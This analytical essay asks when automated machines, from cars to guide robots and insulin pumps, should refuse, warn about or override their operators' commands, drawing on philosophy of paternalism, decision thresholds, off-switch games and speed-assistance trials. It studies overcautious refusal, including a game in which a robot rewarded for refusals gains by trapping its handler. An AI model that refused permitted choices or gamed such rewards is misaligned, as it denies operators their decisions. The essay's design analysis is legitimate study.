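An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks* (Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2012) recounts that a Swedish government announced that all new cars registered by 2012 would have one, and that the next government withdrew the commitment. The paper distinguishes three reasons for such a rule: protecting other people from injury, sparing society the cost of treating and losing drunk drivers, and protecting the drivers themselves. Only the third is always paternalistic.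 Whether the second is paternalistic depends on whether one thinks society is obliged to pay that cost.

The official Swedish commission said interlocks were "mainly" for protecting others, yet its calculations included the deaths and injuries of drunk drivers. It put the cost of interlocks in all Swedish cars at 14 billion kronor a year. Accidents caused by drunk drivers cost about 1.5 billion in material losses and, by the commission's estimate, 5.5 billion in human suffering. Even preventing every such accident would therefore recover only half the cost of the interlocks, unless the equipment became cheaper or brought other health benefits. Leaving out the harm drivers voluntarily did to themselves would weaken the economic case further.

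How much to leave out depends on how voluntary that harm was. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist cite estimates that about half of the drivers killed after drinking are alcoholics, who may not have chosen freely to drink, let alone to drive. Even a moderate drinker decides to drive after alcohol has impaired their judgement. A soft paternalist can therefore count many of these deaths, but probably not all.

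Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist tentatively support compulsory alcohol interlocks. They argue that a paternalistic reason for a rule does not make the rule wrong if there are also good reasons of other kinds. On any single occasion, a roadside police test is more intrusive than a test in one's own car. They would also accept an emergency override if the car recorded the override and prosecutors could follow up.

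Some critics fear that alcohol interlocks make drivers feel less responsible. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist acknowledge that pilots have become complacent with systems that take over a task for a whole flight. They see little reason to expect the same effect from an interlock, because it tests the driver once, before the engine starts, and takes over none of the driving.

A designer must also decide how much risk to others justifies refusing a command. The philosopher Douglas Husak, whom Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist discuss, argues that a single drunk journey is not very dangerous. Someone with a blood alcohol level of 1 gram per litre is three to seven times as likely to cause an accident as a sober driver, but the chance of dying on a five-mile drive is about one in ten million, and even ten times that is one in a million. Yet drunk drivers caused about 108 deaths in Sweden in 2004. A designer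 sets a rule for millions of journeys rather than one, and so should consider the total risk.

Counting every effect on others would go too far. When people injure themselves, somebody has to drive the ambulance and clear the road, but Feinberg notes that if such burdens always justified interference, no choice would be a person's own business. He thinks they are decisive only when society resembles a besieged fort, where one defender who gives up endangers everyone inside. He is less sure about the distress of witnesses. A motorist who makes an illegal turn and kills a motorcyclist without a helmet has to live with a death that a helmet might have prevented. Feinberg calls such distress the strongest non-paternalistic argument for helmet laws, but leaves open whether it is strong enough to justify them.

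A designer can separate protecting others from paternalism by asking whether the risk to others would justify the intervention even if the operator's own safety counted for nothing. Speed limiters, which hold a car to the legal limit, easily pass this test on public roads. *Need for speed* argues that the law should require them in nearly all vehicles, mainly because speeding harms others. A limiter might occasionally endanger its own driver, for instance by preventing them from accelerating out of danger, but drivers can fairly bear some of that risk because they create the danger to everyone else. A limiter also removes an opportunity to practise self-restraint, but that is a small loss compared with a pedestrian's life. On an empty private track, nobody else is at risk, so only the paternalistic reason remains.

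### Which refusals the operator may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues give a table of who has the final say after a machine refuses an order. It is the source of the rule mentioned earlier, that users may overrule a refusal made only for their own safety but not one made to protect the surroundings. An order that would damage the machine, or merely be inefficient, can go ahead in an emergency. The user may also insist on something unethical, antisocial or illegal. In each case, the user must show that they have the authority to overrule the machine, and must accept liability for the result.

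One order can fit several rows of the table. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who needs to reach a hospital and forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The table permits the turn if it is only illegal but forbids it if it endangers other traffic. The AI should follow the strictest row that applies. Otherwise a passenger could endanger a cyclist under the row for illegal orders, and accepting liability would not undo the cyclist's injuries.

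The robot guide dog that refuses to step into the path of a car fits this table badly. Slavkovik and colleagues put it in a group where the human "should not have a choice", because obeying would lead directly to serious harm to the user or someone else. If direct, serious harm to the user is enough to remove the choice, the table's permission covers only minor or remote dangers, which would be hard paternalism in the cases that matter most.

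However, they also describe a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary, and they use this case to argue that people should be able to challenge refusals. The example is an odd choice because the patient bears the risk. Unlike the guide dog's owner, the surgeon knows about the danger, so a machine could act consistently with both examples by refusing only until the operator knows what it has detected. In the rare case where the owner has been told about the car and still wants to step in front of it, the owner may intend self-harm and would also endanger the driver.

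Companies that make conversational AI have published rules on similar choices. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, when someone asks for help with something legal that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. When life is at risk, Claude should at least direct people to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever restrictions the business deploying it has set. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec aim to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and forbid the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm.

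Anthropic's rule on legal but dangerous choices is close to Feinberg's position and more specific than OpenAI's general commitment to autonomy, but both companies wrote mainly for conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cross a flooded road can still change their mind at the water's edge, whereas an AI driving the car takes them into the water by obeying. A rule that favours autonomy in conversation therefore needs a stricter check that the person understands the risk before a machine can safely apply it to a physical order.

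### What law and role change

Some operators' authority has little to do with a right to risk their own lives. American federal aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft's operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot has this authority because one person must be responsible for everyone on board and may have to decide quickly. It does not include a right to gamble with passengers' lives, and the same rules prohibit reckless flying that endangers others.

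A pilot's final authority does not oblige a manufacturer to build an aircraft that obeys every movement of the controls, and regulators have certified airliners with hard limits. Still, there is good reason to design a machine to give weight to a pilot's insistence, because the pilot may have seen something the sensors missed and has a legal duty to act on it.

A patient's authority rests on self-determination. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision alone does not prove that they can't. A capable adult may generally refuse treatment even if death will follow, although mental health law allows some compulsory psychiatric care.

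A patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. If an informed insulin pump user tells the pump to stop, the right supports obeying, after a clear warning about what will happen without insulin. It does not support obeying if the same user demands ten times the normal dose, so the designer would need another reason to comply.

A worker's consent to a risk counts for less. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect employees as far as is reasonably practicable, even when an employee is willing to take the risk. Dworkin lists a related American rule, under which a party that has broken a safety law cannot defend itself by saying that the injured person accepted the risk.

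On Feinberg's account of voluntariness, a hard bargainer in a stronger position can put coercive pressure on someone's choice. A worker with a quota, for example, may call a risk acceptable because they could lose their job if they slow down. An interlock on a mixer should therefore work the same way whether or not the worker is willing to take the risk. This also protects reluctant workers, since a supervisor cannot get the machine to make an exception.

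### One order from three people

Suppose an automated car stops where a river has flooded the road. It estimates that the water is 40 centimetres deep and that the current has a one-in-fifty chance of sweeping the car away, which would probably be fatal. A dry detour would add twenty minutes. Nobody else is nearby, and the car has explained all this to the person in charge. The table shows how the arguments above would apply to three people who each order the car to drive through the water.

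| What the person says | Lone adult | Parent with a young child | Delivery driver at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand. Drive on." | Drives on | Refuses and offers the detour | Refuses, offers the detour and records why the delivery is late |
| "It's shallower than that." | Measures again, and says how sure it is | Refuses unless a better measurement shows it is safe | Refuses unless a better measurement shows it is safe |
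| "The water is rising behind us." | Drives on if staying is more dangerous | Drives on if staying is more dangerous | Drives on if staying is more dangerous |

The most disputed case is an adult travelling alone. When the chance of death is one in fifty, the car should check strictly that the driver is sober, understands the figure and knows about the detour. If so, Mill and Feinberg would let the driver go, even to save twenty minutes. Arneson's argument supports refusing, because twenty minutes is a small loss compared with a life. But the car's estimate could be wrong, and the driver may have a reason they haven't mentioned, so complying seems the better rule. Complying would be less defensible if drivers were doing this all over the county and rescue crews were risking their lives to reach them.

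A young child cannot consent to a one-in-fifty chance of death, and the parent can accept that risk only for themselves. The car should therefore refuse, even though the parent is as well informed as the lone adult. But if the child is seriously ill and the hospital is across the water, delay also endangers the child. The car then has to compare the two risks to the child, and the parent may know far more than the car about how urgent the illness is.

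The delivery driver may be just as competent as the lone adult and even more familiar with the road, but the employer owes the driver a duty of safety, and the delivery schedule puts pressure on the driver's choice. The car records the reason for the delay, which makes it harder for the employer to blame the driver for the car's refusal. The same person in a private car on a day off should get the same answer as the lone adult.

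If the water is rising behind the car, staying put may be the most dangerous option for all three. If it is, crossing protects the child and fulfils the employer's duty, and the car would endanger all three by continuing to refuse.

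## Calculating when to intervene

The car at the flooded road had time to explain the danger and hear an answer. Many machines have less time and a poorer estimate of the risk, so their designers have to decide in advance how likely the harm must be before the machine intervenes. Decision theory offers a simple formula for this.

### Deriving the threshold

The formula uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the command is harmful, given what the machine has detected.
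- H is the harm that results if the machine carries out a harmful command.
- e is the share of that harm that an intervention would prevent.
- C is the cost of a false intervention, in the same units as H.

If the machine complies, the expected loss is pH. If it intervenes, a harmful command still does the part of the harm that the intervention fails to prevent, and a safe command costs C. The expected loss is then p(1 − e)H + (1 − p)C. Intervening is better when this second loss is smaller, which simplifies to:

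p > C / (C + eH)

Suppose a car can block a lane change, and blocking a dangerous one prevents 90 units of harm, so eH = 90. If blocking a safe lane change causes 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1/91, or about 1.1%. If it causes 20 units, perhaps because drivers sometimes change lanes to escape another danger, the threshold is 20/110, or about 18%.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In their version, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the benefit of treating a sick patient to the harm of treating a healthy one.

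Designers can easily forget e. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests treating an unnoticed collision as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. But its calculation assigns no cost to a collision once the alarm has sounded, as if every warned driver avoided a collision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when to intervene depends on the benefit of intervening as well as the probability of failure.

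For a moving machine, e depends heavily on timing. If the car in the example acts so late that it prevents 10 units of harm instead of 90, the threshold with C = 1 rises from 1.1% to 9.1%. If stopping would increase the harm, as it might on a railway crossing, e is negative and the machine should not stop, however dangerous the command is.

### Why most flagged commands are safe

Suppose that one command in 100,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags one safe command in 10,000. Over ten million commands, it produces these results:

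| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Commands flagged | 99 | About 1,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged commands are dangerous. With eH = 90 and C = 1, the machine should still intervene, because it prevents 8,910 units of harm and its false interventions cause only 1,000. With C = 20, the false interventions cause 20,000 units of harm, so the machine does more harm than good despite its excellent detector.

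Catching the one dangerous command that the detector missed would barely change the 9%, but cutting the false flags to one safe command in 100,000 would raise it to about 50%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise argues that because car collisions are rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

*Vision Zero* (2019) explains that because sudden braking frightens the driver and may cause a collision from behind, manufacturers tune emergency brakes to make extremely few false activations and accept that they will miss more real dangers. The American rule on emergency braking, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards: Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), includes two tests for false activation. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away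 from the ground, also has a rule against nuisance activations.

Designers can also reduce C. *Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a mistake doesn't jolt the driver or surprise the car behind. A lower C lowers the threshold, so the car can act on weaker evidence and miss fewer real dangers.

A designer can begin estimating C from crash data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the rate of rear-end collisions on real roads as a benchmark for how often a car may brake without cause. The benchmark is conservative because most needless braking does not cause a collision, but it does not account for fright or lost trust.

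### Estimating the probability

Engineers can measure p by letting a system make decisions without acting on them. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned emergency-braking model that ran this way for its first 10 million kilometres. It logged each moment when it would have braked, and experts reviewed every one to judge whether braking would have been right. The share they approved estimates p for flagged events. This review cannot measure how many dangers the model missed, because the experts saw only the events it had flagged.

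The reviewers also need a definition of "right". *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) finds three in the literature. An intervention is right if the driver would expect the car to brake, if the situation is dangerous by some measure, or if a collision would otherwise have happened. None of these settles every case. The paper's automated method checks whether the car would have crashed if it had not slowed down at all. This suits an inattentive driver, but it also counts braking as right when an alert driver was about to brake anyway, which makes p too high for alert drivers.

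A learned model's stated confidence may be worthless as an estimate of p. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked six vision-language models to diagnose why a simulated robot had failed at a task. The models' stated confidence gave no information about whether they were correct. The order of the answer options had more effect. In three of six comparisons, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna recommend using a model's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

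### Warnings and short delays

When C = 20, blocking every flagged command does more harm than good, but a warning may be a less harmful option. Suppose a warning prevents 40 units of harm when the command is dangerous and causes 0.5 units when it is safe. A warning then does more good than harm if the probability of danger is above 0.5/40.5, or about 1.2%. Flagged commands exceed this threshold, so the machine should warn the operator about them.

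Blocking prevents 50 more units of harm than warning when the command is dangerous, but causes 19.5 more when it is safe. Blocking is therefore better only when p, the probability that the command is dangerous, exceeds 19.5/69.5, or about 28%. Without the option to warn, the threshold was 18%, so the AI should block less readily when it can give a warning that does little harm.

Other fields also use two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has doctors withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low, treat when it is high, and test in between. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies the same pattern to a program that reads a user's email and then does nothing, asks whether to open the calendar, or opens it.

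Whether a question is worth asking depends on the penalty for asking it. In one of Pathak and Krishna's examples, a robot's penalty for a wrong repair equals that of ten retries. If the penalty for asking a person equals one retry, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. This threshold falls to 59% at three retries and 24% at six, and at ten the robot should never ask.

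Horvitz points out that designers who pick a threshold directly are still making assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is. Jev-AD, the driving agent described earlier, holds a command when the estimated probability of explicit harmful intent reaches 0.2. By the formula, this threshold implies that a needless hold is a quarter as bad as the harm that a justified hold prevents. That ratio is hard to defend for an order to ram another car. It is more reasonable if most of the suspicious orders involve minor traffic offences, or if the later collision check would catch the dangerous ones anyway.

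A short delay can help by allowing a second sensor reading. Suppose delaying a flagged command carries a penalty of 0.2 units, and the second reading confirms 95% of the dangerous commands and clears 95% of the safe ones. About 65% of the commands still flagged would then be dangerous, enough to justify blocking them even when C = 20. The table compares the options over the same ten million commands.

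| Response to a flagged command, with C = 20 | Harm prevented minus costs |
|---|---|
| Comply | 0 |
| Block | −11,090 |
| Warn | 3,460 |
| Delay, then block if the second reading agrees | About 7,240 |

This assumes that the two readings make independent mistakes. A reflection that fools a sensor once may well fool it again a second later.

The delay must also leave enough time to prevent the harm. Delaying a lane change keeps the car in its lane, where it may be safe, but a car already heading for an obstacle gets closer while it waits. The simple emergency-braking system that Betschinske and Peters simulate brakes moderately when a predicted collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully at less than 0.6 seconds. It waits only 0.3 seconds to check whether the prediction persists. A one-second delay at the point of full braking would be longer than the time left.

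Time pressure therefore rules out a warning or a delay, so the machine should block at 18% instead of waiting for 28%. But it may also reduce the harm that blocking can still prevent, which would raise the threshold again.

### When a machine should depart from orders

So far we have taken p as given, but in practice, whether an order looks like a mistake depends partly on the machine's model of what the operator wants.

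*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why a machine with an uncertain model should defer to a person who chooses well. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person stops only the bad actions. The case for waiting weakens as the person becomes less reliable and the machine more certain, so a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

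*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what a robot gains by disobeying someone who sometimes makes mistakes. In its model, the person knows what they want, and the robot infers it from a series of orders. The person tends to order good actions, and serious mistakes are less likely than trivial ones.

A powered wheelchair's software can learn from many joystick movements that a user with a tremor likes to stay well away from kerbs. When the joystick jerks towards a kerb, the chair can then keep to the middle of the path, as the user wanted.

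Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose the wheelchair user steers towards the kerb to greet a friend in a parked car. If the chair's model includes only speed and distance from the kerb, the chair will treat the order as another slip. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked a feature the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a fully obedient one.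 Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way to detect a poor model. The robot obeys some early orders, ten in their simulation, and checks for each one whether a model fitted to that order alone would choose the same action. A good model nearly always does, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

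This advice needs changing for self-endangering commands. A trial period of obedience is reasonable for routes and speeds, but one of the first ten orders could kill the user, so fixed safety limits have to apply from the start. In the model, mistakes are also random and average out over many orders, but a driver who has not seen a van would give the same order every time.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that a machine should sometimes act without approval, even when the person is perfectly rational, if the machine has information that the person lacks. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make the decision. This supports warning the operator whenever there is time, although the proof assumes that consulting the person has no drawbacks.

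### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a machine that can recognise dangers a person cannot, such as a robot guiding a blind handler. The handler proposes an action, and the robot obeys or disobeys. Some actions reach the goal at once, some cause harm, and the rest do neither. The robot can tell all three kinds apart, but the handler can recognise only those that reach the goal. If the robot disobeys, nothing changes and the handler proposes again. The game ends when the handler reaches the goal or comes to harm.

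The table gives the payoffs in the version for training learned agents.

| Proposed action | Robot obeys | Robot disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Handler +1, robot 0 | Handler 0, robot −1 |
| Harmful | Handler −1, robot −1 | Handler 0, robot +1 |
| Neither | Handler 0, robot 0 | Handler 0, robot −1 |

When only one move remains, the robot's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and carry out all others. The handler's best strategy is to propose an action that reaches the goal, if any action does.

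Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, which is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. For example, the handler might be on a traffic island with constant fast traffic on both sides. They can safely walk up and down the island, but they never get home because the robot rightly refuses every step into the road.

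The robot earns a point for each of these refusals and nothing for getting the handler home, so it scores higher in the trap. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the handler can avoid this by persistently proposing steps towards the goal, because the robot loses a point each time it refuses one. They conclude that the handler will reach the goal if a safe route exists.

Their argument requires the handler to know which early steps lead towards the goal, but under the game's rules the handler is only guaranteed to recognise the last step. Suppose the handler could walk either to a footbridge that leads home or to the traffic island, and cannot tell which is which. The robot could refuse the footbridge, losing one point, then accept the island and earn more than one point from later refusals.

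This incentive would disappear if the robot got no points for refusing a harmful action but still lost a point for allowing one. It would refuse just as reliably but gain no points from the trap. A small reward for reaching the goal would then make it prefer the footbridge. Hornig and Mirsky present the lack of a goal reward as an advantage because the robot can focus on safety without information about the goal, but without that reward the robot has no reason to avoid traps.

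The game also assumes that the robot always recognises harm. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows how much this can depend on the type of danger. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, a backup braking system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, the system missed 8,387 of 34,663, or about 24%. Its designers accepted misses to keep false braking rare, and they expect the main driving system to handle most crossings.

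In the game, the handler can propose harmful actions without risk because the robot will refuse them. That strategy would be reckless with a guide robot that missed 24% of dangers. If the misses were independent, five harmful proposals would give the handler about a 75% chance of coming to harm. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that safety traps are especially dangerous with faulty systems, since the handler may keep proposing harmful actions until the robot obeys one.

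The opposite error can create a trap. If the robot mistakes a shadow on the only safe route for a hole, it will refuse that route every time.

Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the surroundings never change, and in the game a correct refusal only delays the handler. In real traffic, a gap usually appears, so a refusal at the kerb may delay the handler by only a minute. But waiting can also become dangerous, as it does at the flooded road when the water rises behind the car, so the robot has to keep comparing the risk of staying with the risk of moving.

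### Putting a price on a free choice

The threshold formula counts C only when the command was safe. But if people have a right to take risks with their own lives, interfering with an informed choice may also wrong them when the command is dangerous. A designer can include this by letting q be the probability that the operator is making an informed, voluntary choice, and A the cost of interfering with such a choice. Intervening is then better when:

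p > (C + qA) / (C + eH)

For the flagged commands, p is again 9%, with C = 1, eH = 90 and A = 10. If only 10% of operators know what they are risking, the threshold is about 2.2% and the machine should intervene. If 90% know, the threshold is 11% and it should comply. An operator who shows they have noticed the danger can therefore change the decision even if the danger stays the same.

Designers can set A by asking the operator in advance. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the medical formula to reflect how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. Horvitz's email program let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly. A wheelchair user could say how much they mind the chair stopping them, though an answer given on a settings screen may not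 reflect what they would want in a danger they had not imagined.

A deeper problem is that no fixed value for a free choice would make the formula leave the decision to the driver whatever the risk. Suppose the lone driver on the flooded road can expect to live another forty years. A one-in-fifty chance of death then reduces that life expectancy by 292 days. For the formula to let an informed driver go, as Mill and Feinberg would, the designer would have to value one free choice at about 292 days of life. If the chance of death were one in ten, the value would have to be about four years.

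The alternative is to treat the operator's authority as a constraint. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which is about software assistants, argues that even a large benefit cannot make up for a lack of authorisation. Applied to the flooded road, this means that once the car has established that the driver's choice is informed and voluntary, it stops counting harm to the driver as a reason to refuse, but still counts harm to anyone else.

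A constraint suits Feinberg's view better than a penalty does, but the machine can only estimate q, so the designer still has to decide how much confidence to require. Feinberg's rising standard requires much more confidence before the car drives into a flood than before it exceeds a comfortable speed on a bumpy track.

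## Warning the operator and asking for confirmation

The 40 units of harm that a warning prevents in the lane-change calculation are an assumption, and a real warning may prevent none. A useful warning arrives while the operator can still act, and it states the danger and what to do about it. Warnings must also be rare enough that the operator believes them.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road.

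- While the driver reacts, the car covers 27.8 × 1.5 = 42 metres.
- While it brakes, it covers 27.8² / (2 × 7) = 55 metres.

The warning therefore has to come at least 97 metres before the lorry, when the collision is 3.5 seconds away. If it comes one second later, the car hits the lorry at about 71 km/h. On a wet road, where the car might slow by only 4 metres per second each second, the warning has to come at least 5 seconds before the collision.

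The system that Betschinske and Peters simulate starts to brake 1.6 seconds before the collision. A warning at that moment would be almost useless, because the driver would not touch the brake until a tenth of a second before the impact.

Earlier warnings are more often unnecessary, because five seconds before reaching the lorry, most attentive drivers have already seen it and are about to slow down. A car with a camera on the driver could give fewer unnecessary warnings by warning early only when the driver is looking away.

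A warning cannot help an operator who is unable to respond, no matter when it is given. For this reason, ground warnings in fighter jets did not help some pilots before engineers added automatic recovery.

### Naming the danger

A driver can tell from a beep that something is wrong, but not what. In *Cette décision devrait mettre fin aux horribles bips des nouvelles voitures*, Sabbadini (2026) complains that new cars beep at so many things that drivers no longer know why.

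The insulin pump user who has forgotten taking a lunchtime dose needs a message that mentions it. If the pump asks only "Deliver 6 units?", the user will probably say yes, because 6 units is what they want. "You took 6 units 40 minutes ago. Deliver 6 more?" reminds them of the earlier dose, and adding "Check your glucose first" would tell them what to do.

People seem to welcome warnings about things they cannot see. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) tested an assistant that warns drivers on country roads when they cannot see far enough ahead to overtake safely. All but one participant preferred driving with it, and most said they would almost never turn it off. The warnings were also easy to follow, since drivers only had to stay behind the slower vehicle. But the study did not focus on whether drivers perceived the warnings correctly or found them well timed, and people may be more patient with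 an assistant in a study than in their own car.

### Choosing the form

| Form | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Minor or slow dangers, or support for another signal | An operator who is looking elsewhere misses it |
| Sound | Urgent dangers, wherever the operator is looking | It rarely identifies the danger, and it annoys everyone nearby |
| Spoken reason | Dangers the operator cannot see, with several seconds to spare | It is slow, and noise can drown it out |
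| Vibration or resistance in the control | Orders given through that control, such as pressing a pedal | It gives no reason, and works only while the operator is touching the control |
| Required second action | Orders that are hard to undo, when waiting is safe | With repetition it becomes a habit |
| Enforced delay | Rare orders with grave results, when waiting is safe | It slows down every correct order too |

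A spoken warning suits the flooded road better than the stationary lorry, because a short sentence takes about two seconds, and a car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in that time. Warning lights also have to be simple, because the driver has little time to take them in. U.S. DOT's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values* (2025) draws on a driving-simulator study to advise caution about putting numbers in visual warnings.

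The last three forms can be more than warnings, because a pedal that pushes back is a soft limit and a confirmation screen or delay is an intervention. They need a stronger justification than a warning light does, but they are also harder to miss.

Requiring a second action to confirm an order checks that the operator meant it, which catches slips such as touching the wrong button. But an operator who is angry or in a hurry can confirm an order in half a second without thinking. An enforced delay suits that case better because it gives the operator time to reconsider.

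### The European speed warning

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the limit for the road, which it gets from a camera, a digital map or both. The comparison follows a fixed rule, although reading road signs with a camera usually takes a learned model. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, the European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars sold since July 2024. It is a relevant example because researchers have tested the same function as a warning, a soft limit and a hard limit, although speeding also endangers people other than the driver.

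The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose among four kinds of feedback:

- a flashing light, followed by a sound if the driver keeps speeding
- a flashing light, followed by vibration or resistance in the accelerator
- resistance in the accelerator alone, starting within 1.5 seconds
- speed control, which reduces engine power to hold the car at or just below the limit.

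The delay before the sound or vibration is 6 seconds when the car is slightly over the limit, 4 seconds at 20% over and 3 seconds at 30% over. A driver doing a steady 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone sees the light flash within 1.5 seconds and hears the sound after 4. The sound must stop within 5 seconds, "in order to minimise driver annoyance", and the flashing may stop 5 seconds after that.

So about 14 seconds after starting to speed, the driver may still be going just as fast, with only the limit showing on the display. The sound returns only after certain events, such as the speed dropping below the limit or the car entering a slower zone. In effect, the rule treats a driver who ignores the sound as informed. Stopping the sound is sensible if the driver understood the warning, but it also stops for a driver who didn't notice it.

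Manufacturers must let the driver switch the whole system off, and it must come back on when the driver next starts the car. They may also add a button that mutes one warning, or a setting that keeps the light but removes the sound. Under speed control, the driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer must not require the driver to push the pedal to the floor, although a driver may choose that stricter setting.

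Petrík (2026), in *Pípanie bola len predohra*, reports that the Commission is said to be considering a new generation of the system that could cut engine power. The current rule already allows manufacturers to do this, so the change would matter mainly if it became compulsory.

### Advisory, cancellable and mandatory versions

In *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation* (2008), Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues studied 79 drivers who used cars fitted with a speed limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. While it was on, drivers could cancel it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator. They drove a smaller share of their distance over the limit on most types of road during those four months, but speeding returned to roughly its original level once the limiter was off again.

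Drivers cancelled the limiter most on 70 mph roads. Young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed cancelled it more than others, though they might have benefited most from it. Satisfaction with the system fell at first and then rose over the following months, so people may come to accept a limiter better than a short test drive would suggest.

The French LAVIA trial compared an advisory version of intelligent speed assistance, which only informs the driver, with a cancellable limiter and a mandatory one. The table combines speeding figures from that trial, as shown in Carsten (2017), with the estimates for Great Britain in Carsten (2016), *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance*.

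| Version | Time over the limit on 50 km/h roads (France) | Time over the limit on 90 km/h roads (France) | Estimated cut in injury accidents (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 19.9% | – |
| Advisory | 12.5% | 15.7% | 2.7% |
| Cancellable | 10.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Mandatory | – | – | 28.9% |

The British estimates come from models that link speed to crash risk. No British driver used the advisory version, so Carsten and colleagues scaled its effect from the French results. For the mandatory version, they used the parts of the trial in which drivers had not cancelled the limiter. This probably overstates its effect, because drivers were content to accept the limit at those times.

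*LAVIA* (2007), by contrast, estimated that the cancellable limiter would reduce deaths and serious injuries the most, ahead of the mandatory version, cutting injury rates by 6% to 16% depending on the type of crash and road. The studies disagree about whether removing the driver's choice adds any benefit, but both found the cancellable limiter better than advice alone.

For European drivers, the benefit therefore depends heavily on which option the manufacturer chose. A car that only flashes and beeps is closest to the advisory version, so its effect is likely to be nearer 3% than 12%.

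New York City tested speed limiters that drivers couldn't switch off but could suspend for 15 seconds in an emergency by pressing a button. The limiters stopped city vehicles from accelerating once they were, in most cases, about 11 mph over the limit. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) found that the time these vehicles spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%. The effect was similar in 130 vehicles with a history of speeding. City employees may have behaved better because the vehicles belonged to their employer, but the result suggests that a limiter can keep most of its effect even when drivers can briefly suspend it.

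### Why drivers switch warnings off

The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025. Its report, *Is technology ruining new cars*, found that drivers turn off speed assistance more than any other feature, with 46% doing so at least some of the time. Professional drivers may be more tolerant of it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 truck drivers. According to trans.info, 16% of them did not use speed assistance regularly, compared with 56% for lane keeping. This may be partly because heavy lorries already have a device that caps their top speed, and the European rule suspends some of the speed warnings near that cap.

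The European rule also required manufacturers to report what share of their cars' driving took place with the system switched off. These records are better evidence than surveys because drivers may not remember or admit what they do.

ETSC, a road-safety campaign group, had objected to the sound option before the rule took effect. Its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* pointed out that nobody had tested a delayed sound warning in a trial or simulator, and cited a survey by the car makers' own association, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off sound feedback. The University of Leeds compared the options and found speed control and a resisting pedal acceptable, but concluded that neither a sound nor a vibrating pedal was a good choice on its own.

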